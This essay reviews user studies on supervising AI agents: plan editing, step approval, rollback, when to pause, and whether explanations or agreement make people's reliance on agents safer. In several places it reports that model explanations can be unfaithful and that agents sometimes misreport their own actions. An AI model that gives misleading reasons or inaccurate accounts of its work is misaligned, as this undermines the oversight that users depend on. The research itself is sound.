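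A tree like this could show the museum visitor that the agent saw the museum's own shop in the search results and chose the reseller because it was listed first. This would work only if the agent, or another program reading its trace, identified picking a seller as a choice. In the Microsoft studies, people wrote the lists by hand. An automatically generated list might miss the same assumptions that the agent missed, and two participants in the third study were already suspicious of lists with few or no entries.

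## Does it help to approve or steer each step as it happens?

A trace shows a wrong choice only after the agent has made it, which is too late if the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket. Users can also step in before or during the task. They can edit the agent's plan before it starts, approve individual actions before the agent takes them, or check the result of a step and correct it before the next one begins.

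These forms of involvement catch different mistakes. If the museum visitor's plan lists "find tickets" and "add two tickets to the basket", it contains nothing about the seller to edit. When the agent asks to click the first search result, the visitor can see that it is choosing a seller, but only if they also read the other results. Once the reseller's page has opened, the visitor may notice an unfamiliar name or a booking fee and send the agent back.

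### Editing plans and supervising steps

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested plan editing and step-by-step supervision with 248 people recruited online. Their assistant sent commands to simulated services instead of operating a screen, and showed each command as a card in a chat. It ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model several generations old, so its success rates are a poor guide to how well current agents perform. People's responses to its mistakes are more likely to carry over.

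Each participant did six everyday tasks in one of four conditions. Some could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan, while others could not change it. Some then supervised the work. For each step, they could let the assistant proceed, give it feedback or choose the action themselves, and after seeing the result they could have it try again. Supervision therefore combined approval with correction. The table shows how often the final result was right.

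| Task | Assistant's plan | No involvement | Edited plan | Supervised steps | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
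| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages don't differ reliably, but some individual tasks are informative. The plan for the currency trades put both trades into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it skipped a trade. People who only supervised the steps couldn't add the missing trade, and all of them failed. Those who could edit the plan could have split the step, but few got the right result.

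The plan for the alarms was already correct, and editing made it worse. All three correct plans started at 5.0 on the researchers' five-point quality scale and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. The actual drop may have been slightly larger, because the researchers excluded four participants who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

The trip to Japan was the only task in which supervising the steps clearly improved the result. The assistant tended to pick an itinerary that conflicted with the request, and a supervisor could reject it. But more than three-quarters of the people who supervised this task still got a wrong result.

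Depending on the task and condition, between 79% and 97% of participants who couldn't edit the plans said they trusted the flawed ones to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues think these plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant who could edit the plans wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

He and colleagues call trust calibrated when people trust a perfect plan or distrust an imperfect one. By this measure, participants were right about half the time in every condition, so editing plans didn't help people judge them. The measure is a little harsh. The plan for the credit card payment was imperfect, but trusting it was reasonable because it led to the right result in more than 70% of cases when nobody edited it. Trust in the currency plan was misplaced, since 80% to 89% of the people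 who couldn't edit it trusted it and none of them got the right result.

Supervising the steps didn't help people judge the results either. Their trust matched the outcome about 65% of the time whether or not they had supervised. Supervising did make people less confident and increased their workload. There is no sign that their confidence fell mainly when the results were wrong, which would have made the drop useful.

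All three tasks that people considered risky had flawed plans, and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether people check more carefully when more is at stake.

### Correcting a spreadsheet before the next step

In He and colleagues' experiment, participants couldn't return to the plan once the work began. PISTA, the Excel agent in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (April 2026), lets users redirect it at each step. It edits the workbook by running code instead of clicking, but its changes appear in the user's spreadsheet as it works.

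Eight people first tried a prototype that paused after every step of its plan. They liked following the work in steps, but very small steps felt verbose and disruptive, and very large ones were hard to check. Five of them were reluctant to correct anything because they couldn't predict how a correction would affect later steps.

PISTA therefore pauses only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps, such as whether to summarise the data with a pivot table or with formulas. It groups smaller operations into these steps. At each pause, it explains what it did and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of 500 highlighted values.

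In PISTA, a correction applies only to the current step. If later steps depend on that step, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the original, so users can switch between the two versions and compare them. Before it starts, PISTA also lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values.

In the main study, 16 people did one task with PISTA and another with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five requirements, and participants met 53% of them with PISTA and 50% with the stripped-down version.

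Participants detected an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it (34 and 28 in total). The researchers report no significance test for this difference. Their count includes problems that PISTA itself pointed out, and they didn't plant a fixed number of errors, so one condition may have had more to find than the other. They conclude that participants caught errors that a later review would have missed, but this conclusion rests mainly on interviews. One participant, for example, said they wouldn't have thought to check a formatting rule if PISTA hadn't taken them through it.

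There is better evidence that people understood more with PISTA. After each task, participants explained what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted the steps, reasons, formulas, errors and specific cells they mentioned. The average was 4.4 with PISTA and 2.9 without it (p = 0.015). This count is more convincing than asking people whether they felt they understood, but PISTA had just shown them much of this information, so some may have been repeating what they had read.

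Participants also felt more in control with PISTA, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. Many trusted it more. One of them still checked the work by hand, while another "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The study compared having all the features with having none, so it can't show how much of any difference came from the pauses. Fifteen participants used the branches, but only six used the formula display.

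### Checkpoints and rollback

Pausing matters less if the user can undo a mistake afterwards. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an undo feature into a screen-operating agent called TaskVM. Next to the live application, TaskVM lists what the user wants to change, what must stay the same and what the screen currently shows. Someone who postpones a briefing by a day can tell TaskVM to update the calendar and the team announcement but leave a flight booking alone.

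In TaskVM, the user can pause the agent, edit a value, save a checkpoint or roll back to an earlier one. TaskVM separates actions it can reverse, such as clearing a draft, from actions it can only compensate for, such as sending a correction after a mistaken message. It marks others, such as a completed payment, as irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows the user which effects will remain.

In the user study, 37 people used both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window beside a video of the agent's screen. Of the 35 who reported their earlier experience with such agents, 14 had used one at most twice. The researchers replayed the same recorded agent runs in both conditions, so any differences in the results can't be due to a better agent.

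| | TaskVM | Chat | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 4.4 | 0.003 |
| Perceived control over recovery (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.6 | 0.005 |
| Questions about the task answered correctly | 85% | 73% | 1.0 |
| Corrections that were right by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 1.0 |
| Median time to intervene | 85 seconds | 66 seconds | 0.44 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 30 | 39 | 0.09 |

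Trust rose with TaskVM, but the study doesn't establish that understanding did too. Participants answered questions such as which changes the agent had already made. They got more right with TaskVM than with the chat, but only eight people answered the questions in both conditions. Of those eight, three did better with TaskVM, two did better with the chat and three did equally well. Participants were about 70% confident in their answers in both conditions, so if the higher accuracy with TaskVM is real, they were less overconfident with it. Yang and colleagues describe this as a pattern in their sample, not an established effect.

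The identical success rates for corrections are weak evidence about whether TaskVM helped people to intervene. By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface had been unrelated to success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how people intervened. It seems more likely that something in the study's design, such as the order or the particular tasks people received, largely determined who succeeded with which interface.

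Eleven participants rolled back with TaskVM, 17 times in total, while two did so with the chat, four times in total. Most of the rollbacks with TaskVM came in tasks where participants hadn't been asked to roll back. In separate automated tests with a live agent, TaskVM restored the earlier state in only four of six trials, though the other agents restored it in none of theirs. The study doesn't show whether people check less carefully beforehand when they have an undo button.

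### When people want to be asked

The Apple employees in Cheng and colleagues' study of a simulated agent generally didn't want to follow everything it did. One pointed out that using the agent would save little time or energy if they watched it in full detail. They wanted to see its reasoning when it had to make a decision their request hadn't settled, but not when it clicked the only button on a page.

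Some participants always wanted a plan from the agent, so they could check that it had understood them. Others wanted one only for tasks that were long or complicated, that the agent hadn't done before, or where something could go wrong. One participant wanted the plan to highlight steps such as logging in or paying, so they could approve them in advance. Participants also wanted the agent to tell them when it departed from a plan they had agreed to.

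Participants wanted more control over riskier actions. They consistently expected the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, and they objected when it was about to contact a customer service representative without asking. The amount of money also mattered. One participant thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but would hesitate over larger purchases. Another wanted no updates from the agent until just before the final click.

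Familiarity with the website had the opposite effect. People were happy to delegate work on pages they knew well, but wanted explanations and pauses on pages they didn't. One gave the example of registering a bus card for the first time, which isn't risky, but where "I would want it to go step by step". People therefore ask for the most control where they are least able to recognise a mistake. A first-time user may approve the wrong type of card because it looks as plausible as the right one.

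These opinions come from 20 people who knew they were in a study. All of them worked at one company, and 14 were engineers. Their opinions don't show whether the pauses they asked for would help them catch mistakes.

*Morae* (2025) comes closer to showing an effect on decisions. Morae is a screen-operating agent for blind and low-vision people, who may not be able to tell from the page that there is a choice to make. It pauses when it reaches a choice and lets the user decide. The researchers compared it with two other agents, OpenAI's Operator and TaxyAI, which runs in the browser. They measured the variety of participants' choices by entropy, which is zero when everyone ends up with the same option. Entropy was 1.58 with Morae, 0.86 with Operator and 0.22 with TaxyAI. Participants also found it easier to choose with Morae.

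More variety suggests people's own preferences had more influence on the result, which is what the museum visitor needs, but it doesn't prove they chose well, since random choices would be varied too. One participant was comfortable letting the agent carry on alone, but thought other blind and low-vision users might want more pauses because monitoring is harder for them.

### How often should an agent pause?

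Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of pauses as a trade-off. Every check takes time, but an error unnoticed until the end can force the agent to redo much of the task. If each step of a ten-step task has a 90% chance of being right, the whole task comes out right only about 35% of the time.

Suppose that the user last confirmed the work at step $i$ and will next check it at step $j$. The expected time needed to finish the task is then

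$$T_{i,j} = C_j + q_{i,j}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} f_m\,(D_m + K_m + R_m + V_{m-1})$$

Here $C_j$ is the time the check takes, and $q_{i,j}$ is the chance that every step since $i$ was right. $V_j$ is the expected time from step $j$ to the end if the remaining checks come at the best moments. The sum covers the cases where a step was wrong. With probability $f_m$, the first error was at step $m$. The user then spends $D_m$ finding the error, $K_m$ explaining the correction and $R_m$ waiting while the agent redoes steps $m$ to $j$. $V_{m-1}$ is the expected remaining time counted from the last correct step. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule that takes the least time.

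Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the selected checks and a single check at the end. The selected checks reduced the average task time from 265 seconds to 229, or by about 14%. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra checks made the task about 4.5% slower when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the selected checks.

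Waiting for the agent accounted for 78% of total time, so much of the benefit came from avoiding repeated work. The simulated agent got between 87.5% and 93% of its steps right, a range the researchers based on runs with agents available in 2025. A more reliable agent would have less work to redo, so checks would save less time.

The experiment also measured speed, not how many errors people let through. The model assumes that users recognise any error when they check, and that everything before a confirmed step is correct. In real use, people can confirm a mistake, especially when the error is a matter of preference. In the researchers' preliminary study with eight people, some didn't count it as an error when the agent booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links.

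None of the 48 participants had to confirm every step. No experiment appears to have compared how many errors people accept when they approve every step and when they approve only selected ones, with the same agent and the same errors. The evidence for pausing only at selected steps is therefore less direct.

Some of this evidence points to drawbacks of frequent pauses. Participants in a study by He and colleagues found the work more demanding when they supervised every step, and their average success hardly changed. Those who both edited plans and supervised steps were paid for ten extra minutes on top of the estimated half hour. PISTA's early users disliked very small steps. Seven of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study were dissatisfied with checking only at the end, but one said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

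Frequent pauses for approval may also make people review each request less carefully. Users of Claude Code accepted nearly all permission requests, and in Anthropic's test, people who had seen 50 or more requests were less likely to refuse a dangerous one. If the same happens with screen-operating agents, adding harmless requests could make an important one easier to miss.

In He and colleagues' experiment, the clear benefit of supervision came from a task in which the assistant had to choose between itineraries. Morae's users also benefited when it paused at choices. These results suggest that the content of a pause matters as well as the number of pauses. A pause that shows alternatives lets users compare them, while a request to click a particular link mainly prompts users to agree.

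Someone still has to decide which moments are important. Having the agent pause before irreversible actions is relatively simple and could catch a ticket for the wrong day, but by then the agent has already chosen the seller. Having it pause where it is likely to make mistakes would miss choices that it makes confidently but the user would have made differently. Users' intuitions aren't a reliable guide either. Many of Zhou and colleagues' participants thought shopping was too simple to need many checks, although the agent often failed at it. PISTA's rule works well in a spreadsheet, where a new formula is easy to identify as a consequential step, but choosing a seller on a website is harder to identify because it is a click like any other.

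For the museum visit, two pauses might be enough if the agent recognised that there was a choice of seller. At the search results, the agent could ask whether to buy from the museum's shop or the reseller, whether the visitor prefers Saturday or Sunday, and whether they qualify for a discount. Before paying, it could show the seller, date, ticket types and total.

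## Do explanations, or agreement with the user's own choices, make reliance safer?

When an agent pauses to propose a ticket seller, it may give a reason, or the museum visitor may notice that they would have chosen the same seller. Either could help the visitor judge the agent's work, or simply make them more comfortable with it. Most experiments on this question tested AI advice, so the evidence in this section comes from advice unless it is described as coming from an agent that acts.

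### Reasons that expose errors and reasons that persuade

If the agent explains that it chose the reseller because that site came first in the search results, the visitor can see that this is a poor reason and ask for the museum's own shop. If the agent explains instead that the reseller has Sunday tickets and a secure checkout, both statements may be true, and the visitor will probably approve the purchase.

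Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Designers have mostly hoped that explanations would expose errors, but Buçinca and colleagues point out that this depends on people examining each explanation, which takes effort. In their position paper on screen-operating agents, Chen and colleagues likewise warn that a detailed explanation can make an AI seem more rational and lead people to override their own judgement.

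Experiments have produced mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 and counted seven in which a design change improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six in which it had no explicit effect. Only some of these changes were explanations.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, which may explain the mixed results. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people will often accept the answer unchecked, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier.

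In the earlier example, a two-minute check was worth making only if more than 5% of runs were wrong. An explanation that halves the checking time lowers this threshold to 2.5%, so the user has reason to check more often. But if the explanation also convinces the user that only 2% of runs are wrong, they will stop checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

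The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium ones. A written version of the path ("left, up, right, up") didn't help even in the large mazes, because it took so much effort to follow. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

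These results show that explanations can help, but the mazes were unusually well suited to them. The explanation for every wrong answer contained proof of the error, which people could recognise without knowing the right exit. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found the opposite pattern with explanations that listed the features behind an AI's prediction. Those explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. As the title suggests, people who don't know the answer may be unable to judge whether such an explanation is any good.

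An explanation may therefore be most useful to an agent's user when they can compare it with something on the screen. If an agent reports that a hotel room allows free cancellation and highlights the hotel's cancellation terms, the user can check the claim in seconds. To check a claim that the room is the best value, the user would have to repeat much of the search.

A written explanation may also misrepresent how the AI reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Similarly, an agent could give a sensible reason for choosing a seller when it had chosen that seller for another reason, such as the seller's position in the search results.

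### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca and colleagues tried to get people to engage with explanations by using cognitive forcing designs, which make users think before they see or accept the AI's answer. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and swap it for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements with estimates of flavour and carbohydrates.

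In two ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made them click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then revise it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People who had no AI picked it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, accuracy was almost the same with the forcing designs (57%) as with the ordinary ones (56%). People who resisted more wrong suggestions probably resisted more right ones too.

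Everyone in the experiment who saw a suggestion also got an explanation, so the results can't show that explanations cause over-reliance, though they are sometimes taken as evidence of this. The explanations were far from enough to protect people from over-reliance.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people least liked the designs that helped them most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but differences in trust and willingness to use the system were often small and not statistically significant. The claim rests mainly on a correlation between liking or trusting a version of the system and doing worse when the AI was wrong, which could partly reflect differences between people rather than designs. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge, as a caveat to their own proposals, that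 user satisfaction and oversight may conflict.

The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A gentler form of cognitive forcing gives users part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, though the effect again varied with how much people enjoy effortful thinking and how difficult the task was.

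### Written reasons and highlighting

More recent experiments used language models, which can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults to judge whether examples of a tutor's praise for a student were effective. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled each example, and the researchers arranged for 80% of its labels to be right. In some conditions, GPT-4 also highlighted the relevant words, explained its label in writing, or did both. Every participant judged 20 examples in each condition.

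The table combines the two groups' average results, weighted by the number of people in each.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong | Wrong answers when the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Label only | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Label and highlighting | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Label and written reasons | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Label, highlighting and written reasons | 78% | 12% | 75% |

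Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Both raised the average time per example, from about 6 or 7 seconds with the label alone to between 10 and 13 seconds.

When the AI was wrong, the study counts every wrong answer a person gave as over-reliance, but people got about half of these examples wrong even without AI. A wrong label added about 18 percentage points to that error rate, and written reasons added another 7.

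In signal detection terms, if rejecting a wrong label counts as a hit, the averages in the table give a sensitivity $d'$ of about 0.4 with the label alone and about 0.35 with written reasons. The criterion $c$ rises from about 0.75 to 0.93. This calculation is rough because it uses group averages, but it suggests that the reasons made people more willing to accept the AI's labels without making them better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

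That could still be useful for someone who rejects too much good advice. The trained tutors, for example, rejected more correct labels than the other participants. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) applies this idea by showing supporting explanations only to people who rate their trust in the AI at 4 or lower out of 10.

Some flaws in an explanation are much harder to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement of a moral situation, with the reasoning behind it, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People flagged 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also flagged 16% of sound explanations. An explanation of the museum purchase that never mentions the museum's own shop has this kind of gap, and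 nothing on the screen shows the visitor what is missing.

People also flagged errors less often when explanations sounded confident, in 41% of cases compared with 47% for a neutral tone. These figures include sound explanations, so the confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as some detections. One user of screen-operating agents quoted in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* asked for agents to be "more humble" when they weren't certain, and the experiment somewhat supports that request.

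Giving people clickable sources may be safer than giving them explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

### Explanations from agents that act

Users of screen-operating agents often ask for more explanation. Participants in *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of reusable workflows for web agents, wanted short messages that they could expand for detail, and one wanted commentary while the page was changing. They also wanted confirmation that the agent had done what it reported. Some lost trust when an agent misreported its own actions, which is sensible but depends on users noticing the misreport.

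The experiments with agents described earlier give little reason to expect explanations alone to prevent errors. Fuller messages from a shopping assistant raised trust but did not reliably change how often people reversed its choices. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a redesigned trace that included short explanations hardly changed accuracy. Neither study isolated how explanations affected the errors people caught.

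### Three kinds of agreement

People may also rely on an agent because it seems to choose as they would. It can follow preferences they have stated, reach the choice they would have made, or reason as they would. An agent that does one of these often does the others, but not always.

Suppose a consultant visits the same city every month and always books the same hotel at its non-refundable rate of €110. This month the client may move the meeting, so the consultant asks the agent for the usual hotel but with free cancellation. The agent books the usual room at the non-refundable rate and explains that the hotel is close to the client and cheaper than the alternatives.

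The agent has followed the consultant's usual reasoning and made the usual choice, but it has ignored a stated preference. A room with free cancellation costs €130, which the consultant pays only if the trip goes ahead. If there is a 30% chance that the meeting will move, that room costs €91 on average. The non-refundable room costs €110 whether or not the meeting moves. The consultant may still approve it because the hotel, the price and the reason all look familiar.

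The mistake would be harder to prevent if the consultant had forgotten to mention the meeting. The agent would then have followed every preference it had on record and still booked the wrong room. Past choices are a guide to what someone wants only while their circumstances stay the same.

Agents may also agree with a user in general but not in the details. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared individual shoppers' purchases with those of AI agents simulating them. The agents closely matched the shoppers' decisions about whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match, but their choices of product diverged. For instance, one shopper chose an LG computer monitor, while the corresponding agent chose one from MSI. Likewise, an agent may correctly judge whether the consultant needs a hotel but choose the wrong room.

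An agent may need to ask before buying something, even when the item suits the user's tastes. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) argues that the decision to buy without asking should also depend on the strength of the agent's evidence, the price, the urgency and whether the user can undo the purchase. The models it tested often went ahead when people would have wanted them to stop. Adding a check on the evidence reduced this problem with far fewer interruptions than asking for confirmation every time. People differed on when an agent should stop, and a few examples of a person's own decisions predicted their preference better than any choice of model or instructions. The tests didn't use people's own purchase histories or live shops, so it is unclear how well the method would work for the consultant.

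### Agreement about decisions and reasons

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond when an AI agrees with them about a decision, the reasons for it, or both. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers that the researchers had matched to their questionnaire answers.

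One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the adviser that matched both the decision and the reasons recommended the party because attending would show care. The adviser that matched only the decision also recommended the party, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The adviser that matched only the reasons recommended staying home, saying that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

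When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision, 40% of their choices went to the one that matched only their reasons, 31% to the one that matched both their reasons and their decision, and 29% to the one that matched only their decision. The researchers suggest that people may value a recommendation that differs from their own choice if it appeals to values they share.

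A simpler possibility is that participants ignored the reasons and picked an adviser who recommended what they already wanted to do. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask what they would actually do. Two of the three advisers always recommended the inferred decision, and the third recommended the alternative. If the questionnaire predicted participants' decisions correctly 60% of the time, the first two advisers would have been chosen about 30% of the time each and the third 40%, almost exactly as in the experiment. The study had no adviser that disagreed on both the decision and the reasons, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Between the two advisers that recommended the same decision, matching reasons made no reliable difference.

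Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates. They no longer preferred the adviser that matched only their reasons, and no adviser was reliably more popular than another. They were also less willing to use any of the advisers when the AI had a larger role. They declined all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. They declined all three in 27% of cases when it would draft messages they could edit, but those tasks were different.

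This suggests that people don't treat agreement as sufficient permission to act. But the tasks were hypothetical, and participants didn't see how the advisers would handle them. The experiment measured which advisers people preferred, not whether they could catch an adviser's mistakes, so it can't show that either kind of agreement makes reliance safer.

### When a match is evidence

Agreement between a user and an agent can be good evidence if they reached their choices independently. Suppose that there are two options, that the user picks the better one with probability $u$, and that the agent does so with probability $a$. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a matching choice is right is

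$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{ua}{ua + (1-u)(1-a)}$$

If the user is right 70% of the time and the agent 80%, and they judge independently, a choice they agree on is right about 90% of the time. If the agent always copies the user's choice, that falls to 70%. If it copies the user half the time and judges independently otherwise, a choice they agree on is right about 78% of the time.

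When an agent that has learned the consultant's habits picks the usual hotel, it is partly copying the consultant, so its choice gives little new reason to think the hotel suits this trip. Reasons that match the consultant's are weak evidence too, because the agent may have learned which reasons the consultant finds convincing. The formula also holds only if the user chooses independently, so agreeing with the agent's choice after seeing it is weaker evidence for that choice than having made it beforehand.

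People may also scrutinize an AI's choice less when it matches their own. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people who agreed more with the AI's judgement were somewhat less likely to find an error in its reasoning (a correlation of −0.29). But participants looked for errors before they rated their agreement, so finding an error may have made them agree less. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show that agreement makes people pay less attention.

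### Choosing before seeing the agent's choice

Asking users to choose first keeps their judgement independent, at least initially. Buçinca and colleagues tested this as one of three forcing designs, which as a group reduced over-reliance. The results didn't differ significantly between the three, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than another of the designs, a 30-second wait.

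People who choose first may still abandon a correct answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%).

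Everyone in this experiment chose before seeing the AI's answer, so it can't show whether seeing that answer immediately would have made them do worse. It does show that choosing first offers limited protection. The researchers also tried several kinds of support at a later stage. Participants were more accurate when shown the AI's confidence and their own, while reflective questions from the AI made no reliable difference. Only 18 people tried each kind, so the comparison is tentative.

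If users of a screen-operating agent have to choose first, they do much of the work they wanted to hand over. Asking them only at important choices would reduce that work, and Morae's pauses do something similar. In *Morae*, the ten blind and low-vision participants each completed nine tasks across three applications, using Morae and the two other agents in varying order. Their choices were more varied with Morae, but the study compared complete agents and didn't separately vary whether users chose first, how the agent explained itself or whether it agreed with them.

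A less demanding version would ask users for their conditions instead of a complete choice. Before searching, the agent could ask the consultant what has to be different about this trip, then show the hotel's cancellation terms beside the request for free cancellation. The consultant could compare the two without searching for another hotel. This might reveal when the agent ignores a condition or repeats an old pattern. It wouldn't help if the consultant forgot that the meeting might move, and someone booking in an unfamiliar city might not know which conditions to set.

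## Do people learn software by watching an agent use it?

Suppose an employee has watched an agent file twenty monthly expense reports and now has to file one alone, because the agent is unavailable or gets stuck halfway. Two well-established lines of research on learning give opposite predictions about whether the employee could do it.

### Two opposed predictions

A worked example shows a problem and the steps that solve it. Lewis and Barron, who study software training, cite a broader definition that covers any step-by-step demonstration of how to do a task, and argue that it fits animated demonstrations of software. This definition would also fit a live view of an agent using software.

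Beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems themselves. The psychologist John Sweller attributed this to the limits of working memory. A beginner looking for the command that splits a hotel bill has to remember the goal, guess at menus and keep track of what has failed. That leaves little capacity for noticing how the program is organised. If Sweller is right, an agent that opens the correct menu straight away spares the beginner a search that would have taught them little.

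Research on practice and recall predicts that people will learn less software by watching an agent use it than by using it themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of evidence on AI and learning, draws on the distinction between performance, which is how well someone does a task while practising it, and learning, which is what survives a delay and a change of conditions. Practice that feels harder because people have to retrieve a step from memory or find their own mistake often produces more durable learning. Psychologists call such obstacles desirable difficulties. In a 2006 study by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who reread a passage remembered more of it five minutes later, but students who had tried to recall it remembered more after a week. An agent that finds every menu and fixes every mistake removes these difficulties.

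The two predictions hold under different conditions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Worked examples help people who can't yet find the solution alone, if they try to understand why each step is there. This benefit shrinks as people learn more, and can reverse. Difficulties help people who have some chance of overcoming them. In a trial of 329 students that Fan describes, the odds of a revision were about three times as high with direct feedback on students' work as with reflective questions, because novices often couldn't act on the questions.

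An employee who is new to the expense program might therefore learn best by studying how the agent files the first report or two and then filing the rest without it. If the agent files all twenty, the employee sees more examples but gets no practice.

### What people kept from software demonstrations

Susan Palmiter tested animated demonstrations in the early 1990s with HyperCard, an Apple Macintosh program for building stacks of linked cards. One group learned procedures from the demonstrations, another learned from written instructions, and a third saw the demonstrations and heard the instructions read aloud.

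During training, people who watched the demonstrations were faster and more accurate than people who read instructions. A week later, everyone did the same tasks and some similar ones without any instructions. The readers were now faster than the people who had watched, and just as accurate. People who had watched the demonstrations and also heard the instructions performed much like those who had only watched.

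Palmiter attributed this to people mimicking the demonstrations. Someone reading instructions has to find the button each sentence refers to, which is slow but requires some thought about the program, whereas someone who has just seen the action can copy it. People did learn something from the demonstrations, since their accuracy held up after a week, but they remembered the procedures less well than the ease of training had suggested.

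An agent's user would probably learn less than Palmiter's participants did, because the participants carried out the procedures themselves during training, while the user only watches. The result also gives little reason to expect that an agent could solve the problem by announcing each click. A commentary that explained why each step was necessary might work better, but the experiment didn't test this because its spoken instructions only described procedures.

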